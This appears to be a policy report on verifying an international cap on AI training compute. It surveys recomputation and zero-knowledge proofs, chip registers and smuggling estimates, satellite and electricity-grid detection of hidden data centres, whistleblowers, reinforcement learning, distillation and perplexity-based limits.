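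These figures are probably too low because they assume that full training has the same overhead as LoRA. LoRA freezes most of the weights, so the operator can commit to them once and reuse the commitment, but full training changes all the weights at every step. At the speed that Liang and colleagues measured, a single A100 would need almost four hours to commit to one new set of 100 billion weights.

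Faster hardware would help. Xia and colleagues review twenty hardware designs that speed up zero-knowledge proofs, some by a factor of several hundred. Only three had been tested on neural networks, all of them small image classifiers. Speeding up one part of a proof also tends to leave another part as the bottleneck.

Sampling reduces the computation needed much further. The operator could commit to everything during the run and later prove only the parts that the verifier picks. This already looks practical for inference. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could generate proofs for about 11,000 answers a day from a model with 13 billion weights. If all the proofs succeed, the verifier can be 95% sure that the operator misreported less than 0.028% of its answers.

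Sampling works for training too, but only if the samples are very small. Even if the run were split into 100,000 segments, proving 300 of them would take at least 4.3 million chip-days, or 15 times the computing of the original run. But training the example model on a single text of 2,048 tokens takes one chip about three seconds, so a proof would take four to nine hours, and 300 proofs would take 53 to 118 chip-days.

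For this to work, the operator must have committed to each text's contribution to each update, and the verifier needs some assurance that the contributions add up to the new weights. Xia and colleagues list designing such a scheme as an open problem. They cite a fine-tuning system that commits to intermediate results in a similar way but rechecks them on trusted hardware. That system slowed training by 11–36%.

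Current zero-knowledge systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one an ordinary training run performs. The proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips train with rounded decimals, so these systems first convert the model to whole numbers. A proof could in principle imitate the chip's rounding, but Cankaya describes this as an open and intricate problem. Until someone solves it, recomputation in a sealed facility is the more realistic choice for large runs.

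### A second run that nobody declared

Recomputation and cryptographic proofs can prove what a declared run did, but not that no other run took place. Suppose an operator trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the cap, and keeps a perfect transcript, while secretly training a forbidden model on 10,000 other chips in the same building. None of the segments in the transcript is false, so ε is zero and no number of checks will reveal the second run. A flawless zero-knowledge proof wouldn't reveal it either. Shavit likewise says that companies that voluntarily published hashed transcripts would not prove that they hadn't also trained other models.

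To close this gap, the operator has to account for everything its chips did. Records from network taps or snapshots of chip memory help, because the operator must match each one to a declared job. But a hidden run may leave no such record, for example if it stays within a group of chips that is tapped only on its external links. Cankaya therefore proposes accounting for the chips' time and memory as well.

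Accounting for time, as described in the previous section, means comparing the computing that all the declared work needed with what the chips could have done. This comparison has to be very precise. Llama 3's training sustained between 38% and 43% of its chips' peak speed. If a verifier knew only that a declared run fell somewhere in that range, up to 12% of the chips' time could be unexplained. At the example site, that is equivalent to about 11,600 chips, which could reach the cap in 25 days.

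Exact reruns can narrow the range. Rounding errors depend on the batch size, the software and how the operator divided the work among its chips. If a rerun reproduces the errors exactly, the verifier knows how the operator did the calculation and can time the same method on the same type of chip. An operator with a secret, faster method that gives identical results could still hide work in the time saved.

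Declared work can also take less computation than it appears to. Xia and colleagues cite an attack by Gong, Liu and Li, who chose the weights of an apparently large model so that it reduces to a much smaller one. A zero-knowledge proof of the model's answers is still valid. An operator could claim that its chips were busy serving customers with the large model, but run the smaller one and use the time saved to train something else. The verifier would have to check that the declared models really need as much computation as the operator claims.

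A verifier can look for a hidden model by accounting for memory, since the model has to be stored somewhere. A model of 100 billion weights, with its running averages, fills the memory of fifteen H100s. The verifier could ask the operator what each part of a chip's memory contains and check random positions, giving the operator a deadline to respond, but this is difficult while the chip is working and its memory keeps changing. It is simpler to wipe a rack of servers regularly, for example once a week, so that a hidden run loses its progress unless the operator has copied the weights elsewhere.

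A rack of 72 GB200s can do about 4 × 10^22 FLOP in a week, far below a cap of 10^25. To continue a run after the wipe, the operator would have to smuggle 1.2 terabytes past the taps. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep hidden signals, such as radio or noise on the power lines, below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, the transfer would take 300 years. Hiding the data in answers to customers is faster, but it would still take about 20 years with one rack's share of that traffic, by the estimate in the previous section.

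Wiping works much less well in other cases. A 100-megabyte LoRA add-on could get out in nine days at one kilobit per second, so wiping wouldn't stop an operator from secretly fine-tuning a permitted model. And a declared training cluster can't be divided into isolated racks, because its chips have to exchange data constantly. If all 100,000 chips at the example site form one cluster, they can do 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP between weekly wipes, more than twice the cap. The verifier of such a cluster has to rely mainly on accounting for time, or on taps on the fast links inside it.

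So far these methods are mostly theoretical. Amodo Design has run early experiments with memory wiping, and Cankaya mentions an unpublished study of accounting for chips' resources. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has shown that a timing test over a network can distinguish one AI server's memory from its neighbour's. The accounts also start from the operator's own list of chips, so they can't reveal a run on chips missing from the list.

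## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

Every check described so far covers only the chips on the operator's list, so all of them would miss a training run on undeclared chips. In the running example, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach the cap of 10^25 FLOP in 289 days. They would make up about 0.005% of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten give as the world total, and would draw roughly 1 megawatt, about as much as a large hospital.

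To guard against undeclared chips, a verifier can track every chip from the factory so that none goes missing, or search for the buildings that hold missing chips. Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and many small ones can train a model together, whereas the chips all come from a few factories.

### Following each chip from the factory

TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. It also dominates the packaging step that joins an AI processor to its memory, at a scale no other company can yet match. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a supply chain this narrow makes it feasible to track every new chip through manufacture, testing, packaging and installation.

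In practice, each company that handled a chip would have to confirm that it had received it. The last entry in the register would name a declared site, where inspectors could match the serial number. The verifier could then do a simple sum:

missing chips = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips in transit or storage − chips confirmed destroyed

Memory sales would provide a cross-check, because each model of chip uses a fixed number of memory stacks. The register would also need records from Chinese manufacturers. By April 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

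Koopmanschap and Barten add two rules to the register. Nobody could send chips or chip-making equipment outside the agreement without special permission, and any factory that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop production. They expect these rules to be sufficient today because a plant that makes leading AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret. Secret factories would become more plausible if simpler chips were enough for a violation. Even then, a factory would be easier to find than the data centres that received its chips.

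Governments have already tried some chip tracking informally. In March 2025, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country (Fortune, 2025), and Malaysia set up a task force to tighten its rules.

### What went missing under export controls

The American ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022, is the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

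Epoch based this number on two calculations. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate supply chains. Epoch discounted these allegations for possible errors, then scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gave about 700,000. The two results are reassuringly close, but both ranges are very wide. For the first calculation, Epoch had to assume that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of the smuggling.

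A comparison of purchases with chips on site found a gap at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 doesn't show where the chips went, and in Epoch's model it is possible that none of them reached China. A treaty register would routinely reveal discrepancies like this, and the operator would have to explain them.

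Customs records can reveal missing chips without help from the companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $30,000 per H100, the gap would pay for roughly 100,000 chips. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap is a lead for investigators, not proof. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced diverted chips through six months of government records and trade data. It considers its total almost certainly too low.

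A treaty register should lose far fewer chips than export controls have. China didn't help enforce those controls, because selling smuggled chips isn't illegal there, whereas under a treaty the importing government would also have promised to report the chips. But the register could still afford to lose very few. If it lost 0.03% of 20 million chips, a hundredth of the estimated share that smugglers took, someone could use the missing 6,000 chips to reach the training cap in 48 days.

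### Chips sold before any register existed

A register can track new chips from the day it starts, but someone has to trace the millions of chips already sold. Scher and colleagues would begin with several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, start-ups such as Cerebras, and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Governments could easily get records of university purchases too.

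Outsiders have already traced most chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI had matched 15.7 million to a named company. About 1.1 million of the rest belonged to unspecified owners in China, and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest possible hidden cluster. That limit is very high, since a million H100s could reach the cap in seven hours.

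Knowing who bought a chip doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track locations, and its figures for China leave out smuggled chips, so a smuggled chip may still be listed under the company that first bought it. The risk of undeclared chips is probably concentrated among smaller buyers, because five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power and could declare most of their chips from their own records.

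Fewer chips have a known location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15% of the world's AI chips. That figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which in late 2025 covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's *Methodology* put the coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Epoch mostly looks for large sites that started operating in 2024 or later, so the uncovered share includes many ordinary data centres that nobody has tried to hide. Most of these would presumably appear in operators' declarations at the start of an agreement.

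A treaty body could count chips more accurately than Epoch because it would have the manufacturers' serial numbers instead of estimates based on revenue. It would still have to decide how to treat chips whose owners say they scrapped or resold them years ago. Epoch's sales figures don't subtract retired chips. If owners can't produce the remains or a receipt, the verifier can't tell a scrapped chip from a hidden one, and 1,000 such chips out of 20 million would be enough for the run in the example.

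### Checking where a chip is

Attestation could also show roughly where a chip is, if a server at a known place sends the challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the response time sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × response time / 2

If a chip replies to a server's message within four milliseconds, it must be within 600 kilometres of the server, because the signals cannot travel faster than light. The chip is usually much closer than that, since signals in fibre-optic cables travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and network equipment adds delays. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

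Such a check could show that a chip sold to a company in Virginia had not gone to another continent, but not whether it was still in its declared building or in a warehouse an hour away. Scher and Thiergart regard this imprecision as an advantage for the operator, which doesn't have to reveal the exact site. But the imprecision also makes location checks much less useful against a government that hides chips within its own borders than against smuggling.

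As with other attestations, Scher and Thiergart see theft of the chip's private key as the main security risk. If a chip stops replying, the verifier learns that it may be missing, but not where to look.

### Satellite images

Large data centres are easy to see from above. Epoch AI searches satellite images for outdoor cooling equipment, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. It can then estimate the site's power from the number and size of the cooling fans. At a Google data centre in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. By Epoch's own analysis, about 80% of its estimates of a site's computing power draw are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

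Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA already uses satellite images to check what states declare about their nuclear activities and to plan visits. They suggest that an AI agreement could include a promise not to interfere with other countries' observation, as the START treaties did.

Satellite images are thought to reliably reveal only data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten take this limit from a classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images and missed every smaller one. They attribute the difference to cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, which only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with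 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Only four data centres in the test were below 10 megawatts. But the example's 1,000 chips would use only about a tenth of that power, so satellites would have to improve a lot to find them. A site just under 10 megawatts, with 9,000 H100s, could reach the cap in 32 days.

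### Searching the electricity grid

Electricity companies know how much power every customer uses, including those in buildings that look ordinary from above. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates how well the American grid could reveal hidden training. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could stay unregistered under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. With cooling, the site would use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 households.

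A site with its own meter should be easy to find because AI chips run day and night. Parshall divides a building's average power use by its peak. This ratio is about 0.5 for a typical business, which closes at night, and close to 1 for one that runs constantly. In a sample of 796 buildings that used more than 50 kilowatts on average, only six had a typical monthly ratio above 0.9. If that sample is representative, inspectors would have about 3,700 such buildings to visit nationwide. The 1,000-chip site in the example would be among them, since it would use about 1.6 megawatts by Parshall's figures, well above the 50-kilowatt cutoff.

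Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic. They point out that cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories also use power around the clock, so a steady load of 1 megawatt doesn't identify a data centre. Both conclusions can be right, because power records may not identify a hidden data centre but may still shorten the list of buildings enough for inspectors to visit all of them.

Electricity companies have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro, the province's electricity company, used about 9,000 measuring devices to compare the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters. It eventually cut the theft by over 80%.

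A hidden site that shares a meter with a much larger customer is harder to find, and here Parshall can only calculate how many random inspections it would take. About 235,000 American sites use enough electricity for a 16-chip cluster to go unnoticed. Parshall assumes chips about twice as fast as in the running example, so a run of 10^25 FLOP spread over two years needs only about 200 of them, or 13 small sites. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors have to visit a share x of the candidates, where:

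1 − (1 − x)^13 = 0.95

This gives x = 21%, or about 48,000 visits in two years. For larger runs the number falls, because there are more hidden sites to find:

| Size of hidden run | Inspections a year with 16-chip sites | Inspections a year in the worst case Parshall considers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 270 | 800 |

For comparison, the American workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Parshall concludes that the task is manageable but that inspectors might miss a run of 10^25 FLOP. A lower cap would be much harder to enforce. By the same formula, a run of 10^24 FLOP would need only two of the small sites, and inspectors would have to make about 91,000 visits a year.

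The most important assumption behind these bounds is that the hidden chips take their power from the grid. Parshall leaves sites that generate their own electricity to future work, so the bounds don't cover a remote site with its own power plant. An existing factory with its own generators would be a smaller gap, because the electricity it sells is metered and it has to report its generation every month. The calculation also assumes that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips. If inspectors recognised only half of the hidden sites they visited, they would need twice as many visits to catch a run of 10^25 FLOP.

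Finally, Parshall assumes that the meter readings are honest. This is reasonable when a government is looking for a private company hiding from it. But a foreign verifier would have to rely on electricity companies that the suspected government regulates or owns, and a government that hid a training run could also supply false readings. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful that states would share this kind of data, because it is less sensitive than most intelligence.

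Sharing customers' electricity data may also be a problem within a country. Sacramento's electricity company gave the police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued. But Parshall notes that American law protects businesses less than households against such searches, and a home is an unlikely place for even 16 chips because of the power and cooling they need.

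### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Workers at a hidden site know about it even if little is visible from outside. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well, and both have a long record in other fields. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016, three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank paid $415 million, and the informants received $83 million.

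The chance of a leak grows with the number of people who know. If each of them has a 1% chance per year of reporting the site, the verifier has a 95% chance of hearing about it within a year when 300 people know, but only a 10% chance when ten do. A small site doesn't need many staff. Parshall estimates that 16 chips need about one hands-on repair a year, so 1,000 chips would need about 60, which a single technician could handle. Electricians, suppliers and network providers might also notice something unusual, but may not know what they have seen.

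Reporting a hidden site is also much more dangerous when the government runs it. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors hold regular in-person interviews, so that employees don't have to find a way to contact them. An agreement could require each state to make chip engineers and data-centre staff available. Employees could still lie to protect themselves or their country.

Financial records could also help expose undeclared chips, and they depend less on individuals taking personal risks. Banks already have to report suspicious payments, and Wasil and colleagues propose that they also flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware. A thousand H100s cost about $30 million, which is small for a data centre but large enough for a bank to notice. Baker and colleagues add that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so suppliers' documents could reveal an unregistered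 site.

Intelligence agencies can combine all of this with intercepted communications and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it hard to estimate from public information how small a site the agencies could find. Agencies may refuse to show their evidence to other parties because doing so would reveal their sources. They could still give inspectors an address to visit, if the agreement allows inspections at undeclared sites.

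### Whether the search for hidden chips fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: monitoring known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They argue that finding hidden chips will become impossible first. As training methods improve, developers will need less compute to build a dangerous model, so an agreement will have to lower its cap. A lower cap makes monitoring known chips and tracking new ones more expensive, but both still work because inspectors deal with each chip individually.

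Lowering the cap on training compute makes hidden chips harder to find. With a cap of 10^24 instead of 10^25 FLOP, an operator could finish a forbidden run in 289 days with 100 chips instead of 1,000. The smaller site uses less power, employs fewer people and resembles many more legitimate buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They don't think a verifier could fully rule out even a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

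Their paper also gives the best reply to this argument. If a register records every new chip, nobody can add to a hidden stock, and the verifier has to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. The chips found in that search are permanently accounted for, and the rest gradually wear out or become obsolete.

A register would stop the problem from growing, but searching once may not be enough. AI chips last for several years, and the 1,000 chips in the example need only 289 days to complete the training run. A search would have to find them within months of the run's start to prevent it, and the methods above are weakest for sites of that size.

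Lowering the cap would also require a new search for smaller groups of chips. A verifier might reasonably be satisfied at the start that nobody had hidden 1,000 chips in one place. If the parties later lowered the cap to 10^24 FLOP, the verifier would have to look for groups of 100 chips, including some that the original agreement may have exempted.

Some chips will probably also go missing from the register. If the world's stock of AI chips continues to grow 2.6-fold a year from the equivalent of 20 million H100s, manufacturers will add 32 million in a year. Losing one in 10,000 would put 3,200 chips outside the agreement every year, enough for three more clusters like the one in the example. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that small quantities would be easier to divert in transit. A verifier would therefore need to keep searching, though with a good register it would be looking for thousands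 of chips rather than hundreds of thousands.

Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on finding hidden sites, because progress may be easier on the other two tasks. Growth in chip production is a strong reason to begin with the register, which governments could start before they agree on any cap. At the current rate of growth, starting the register a year earlier leaves about 60% fewer chips to trace afterwards.

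## Reinforcement learning, efficiency gains and capability limits

AI models can keep improving even if every chip is registered and every declared run stays under the cap. With reinforcement learning, much of the computation used in training looks like ordinary use of a model, and better methods produce more capability from the same amount of computation. OpenAI has proposed a limit on measured capability as well, but checking it requires running the model.

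### Training that is mostly inference

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and neither it nor the scoring changes the weights.

Inference's share of the computation depends on how many attempts the model learns from. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and learning from one takes about six. If the model learns from every attempt, inference makes up a quarter of the operations. But *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* cites several papers suggesting that a model learns about as fast from the most informative 5% of attempts alone. If it learns only from those, inference makes up 87% of the operations (2 / (2 + 0.05 × 6)).

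Whether those operations count can decide whether a run breaks the cap. Take the earlier example of a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of pre-training. Suppose it then generates 25 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from 5% of them:

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Generating attempts | 2 × 10^11 × 2.5 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^24 |
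| Learning from 5% of them | 6 × 10^11 × 1.25 × 10^12 | 0.75 × 10^24 |

The total is 6.75 × 10^24 FLOP without the generated attempts, which is under a cap of 10^25. Including them raises it to 11.75 × 10^24, which violates the cap. The formula based on training tokens omits the attempts that the model didn't learn from. A count based on chips and time includes them, but only if the operator discloses that those chips were used for the run.

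*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum discussion, estimates that reinforcement learning used almost as much computing as pre-training in xAI's Grok 4 and possibly in OpenAI's GPT-5, both from 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began growing almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reinforcement learning and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

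Reinforcement learning is inefficient. In pre-training, a model learns something from every token, but a long attempt at a task may yield only a single "right" or "wrong". *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that this reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. A compute cap would therefore restrict reinforcement learning quite tightly if it counted the attempts, but would miss most of the compute used if it left them out.

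Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the effect of growing inference on governance depends on whether the inference serves customers or feeds training inside the company. An agreement could count computation by its purpose, as Dean and Larsen do, and include any inference whose output is used in training. The verifier would then have to find out where the output went, because the computation is the same for both uses.

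Bandwidth limits and sensors are also less useful for detecting reinforcement learning, because the chips that generate attempts are running inference. These chips only have to send out text and occasionally receive new weights, and their power draw looks like that of any other inference. The dip in current that Gargiulo and Kulp found to be the clearest sign of training would appear only on the chips that update the weights.

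### Whether to verify only inference at first

Banning weight updates altogether avoids the counting problem. The operator then has to show that its chips run only permitted models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls this inference-only verification and contrasts it with training verification, which checks that training stays within agreed restrictions, such as a FLOP limit.

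According to Lui, the verification plan of AI 2040, a proposal by Lifland and colleagues for slowing AI development internationally, starts with inference only and adds verified training later. There is a good case for that order, because checking inference requires only a list of permitted models and rerunning a sample of their answers, which takes far less computation than repeating a segment of training. In a forum post, *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville) expects that an emergency pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the technical tools aren't ready. Working tools could make a pause much less disruptive by allowing the data centres to reopen and go on serving customers.

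Lui warns against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification, but doesn't dismiss it or want to go straight to training verification. Inference-only verification would support a global pause on training, while training verification is arguably harder to build but would let some training continue. If engineers built only the inference tools, governments that wanted to permit training for purposes such as medical research would have no verified way to do so.

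Reinforcement learning is another reason for caution. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers an operator that generates attempts on its declared inference chips and updates the weights at a hidden site with about 5% of its computing. The essay concludes that the prototypes of the time would hardly slow such an operator, and that a verifier would need at least one of these stricter checks:

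- accounting for more than 95% of the declared chips' computation or memory
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes
- rerunning outputs so exactly that less than 0.01% of the outgoing traffic could carry hidden data

Any of these would probably delay a cheater by at least a year, unless AI systems were already good enough to find new training methods quickly. The essay originally left open whether anyone could build the checks at short notice. In a later edit, its author was more hopeful, especially about accounting for memory and rerunning outputs.

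*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference. Fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology, but Ansari finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Starting with inference still seems sensible for an emergency pause, but an agreement meant to last years would probably need training verification too.

### How a fixed cap loosens

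Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of g every year, a cap of C FLOP permits after t years what would have taken this much at the start:

C × g^t

If g is 3, then after two years a cap of 10^25 FLOP allows training that would once have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP. To hold ability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Under that lower cap, the 1,000 hidden chips in the running example could finish a forbidden run in 32 days instead of 289.

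Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic efficiency gains (g) precisely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute required for a given performance halved every 2 to 22 months, or fell roughly 1.5-fold to 64-fold per year.

More recently, Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of using models to reach a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This isn't a value for g, because a fall in the cost of use doesn't imply an equal fall in the cost of training. But it still matters under a training cap. At that rate, the same money pays for about 170 times as many tasks after two years, so a company could put far more AI systems to work without training anything above the cap.

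The newest evidence comes from pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed, on behalf of METR, OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Both extra compute and better methods reduce loss, so the figures don't show how much of the change came from efficiency.

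The acceleration may also be temporary. In a forum comment, gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. The commenter doesn't claim to know this, but thinks METR should have included it as the default explanation.

AI may be speeding up the search for better methods as well. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, METR estimated that AI research at Anthropic was progressing twice as fast by October 2026 (range: 30% faster to three times as fast). If training efficiency also improved at twice the pace, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and a cap would loosen as much in one year as it otherwise would in two. A treaty body would need good data on these gains to adjust the cap, and companies may not want to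 provide it. Anthropic didn't let METR publish the company's own assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms.

Efficiency gains may weaken a low compute cap more slowly than a high one, because many improvements help large runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. Measurements on the largest runs could therefore overstate the gains available under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. But researchers restricted to that cap would look for methods that work well at that scale.

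### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can also benefit from training that someone else has already done. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Suppose the teacher is the model with 100 billion weights from the example above. It writes a trillion tokens, and a student with 10 billion weights learns from them. The student's compute depends on what counts:

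| What counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10^22 |
| Also generating the teacher's text | 2.6 × 10^23 |
| Also pre-training the teacher | 6.3 × 10^24 |

The student complies with the MIRI draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP unless the teacher's pre-training counts too. Counting it would close the loophole, but that rule would be hard to apply. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models, so almost any new model learns a little from older ones.

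Inference-only checks don't solve the problem, because the teacher may be a permitted model giving genuine answers. The violation happens where the student is trained, which may be a site the verifier doesn't know about. The teacher's owner may not know about the training either, since a developer can collect the answers as an ordinary customer.

Limits on the strongest models reduce what others can gain from distillation. Lifland and colleagues argue that this is a reason to slow American companies even without a treaty, because Chinese companies would then have less capable models to distil from.

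### Restricting the research itself

An agreement could try to keep the cap from loosening by banning research into better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help to verify such a ban. Eight target covert projects, twelve target declared organisations, and five target the use of declared chips. The other three would prevent dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading.

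The experiments need little computing. Scher cites an estimate by Barnett that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. At the speed in the running example, eight chips do that much in less than four days. The MIRI draft requires clusters to move into declared facilities only if they have more than sixteen H100s, so many of these experiments could run on unmonitored chips.

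Inspectors would have a better chance of catching the next step, which is testing new methods on more chips. Researchers have to do this because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale. A covert project would want to use the large declared clusters for these tests and for the final training run. Scher proposes that inspectors check the code of training runs on those clusters for new methods. An AI reviewer could read the code and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would need to be sure that it had received the code that actually ran and that nobody could trick it.

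Similar reviews could cover training data. If an agreement limited how much AI-written text developers could train on, for example to prevent distillation, inspectors could run detectors on the data. They would first have to verify that the developer trained on that data, and Scher thinks the methods for verifying this are not ready yet.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective against covert projects. Probably only tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, which is few enough for agencies to watch the most likely candidates. This advantage would shrink if AI systems took over the research, because they could develop and test ideas in a hidden data centre with few people who might reveal it. Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem for research restrictions, and is unsure how well countries could verify the restrictions overall.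 A government could also abuse the proposed monitoring to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

### Limiting how well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a limit based on ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity shows how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text. Its logarithm is the pre-training loss that METR analysed:

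log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is 1.39 and the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a log-perplexity of 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.5.

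On OpenAI's test text, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal, that developers agree on limits and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. At the pace METR measured for 2026, log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace.

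A perplexity limit has a clear advantage over a compute cap because more efficient training methods bring a developer to the limit sooner without loosening it. But developers could still save up better methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that progress could then jump if the parties relaxed the limit, or if someone broke it or stole the methods. They consider the proposal good but weaker than some alternatives, and would like it to restrict research on pre-training methods too.

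The limit would not cover reinforcement learning, since perplexity describes a model as it is after pre-training. This is one of three drawbacks raised by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with scores on a capability index called AECI:

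| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
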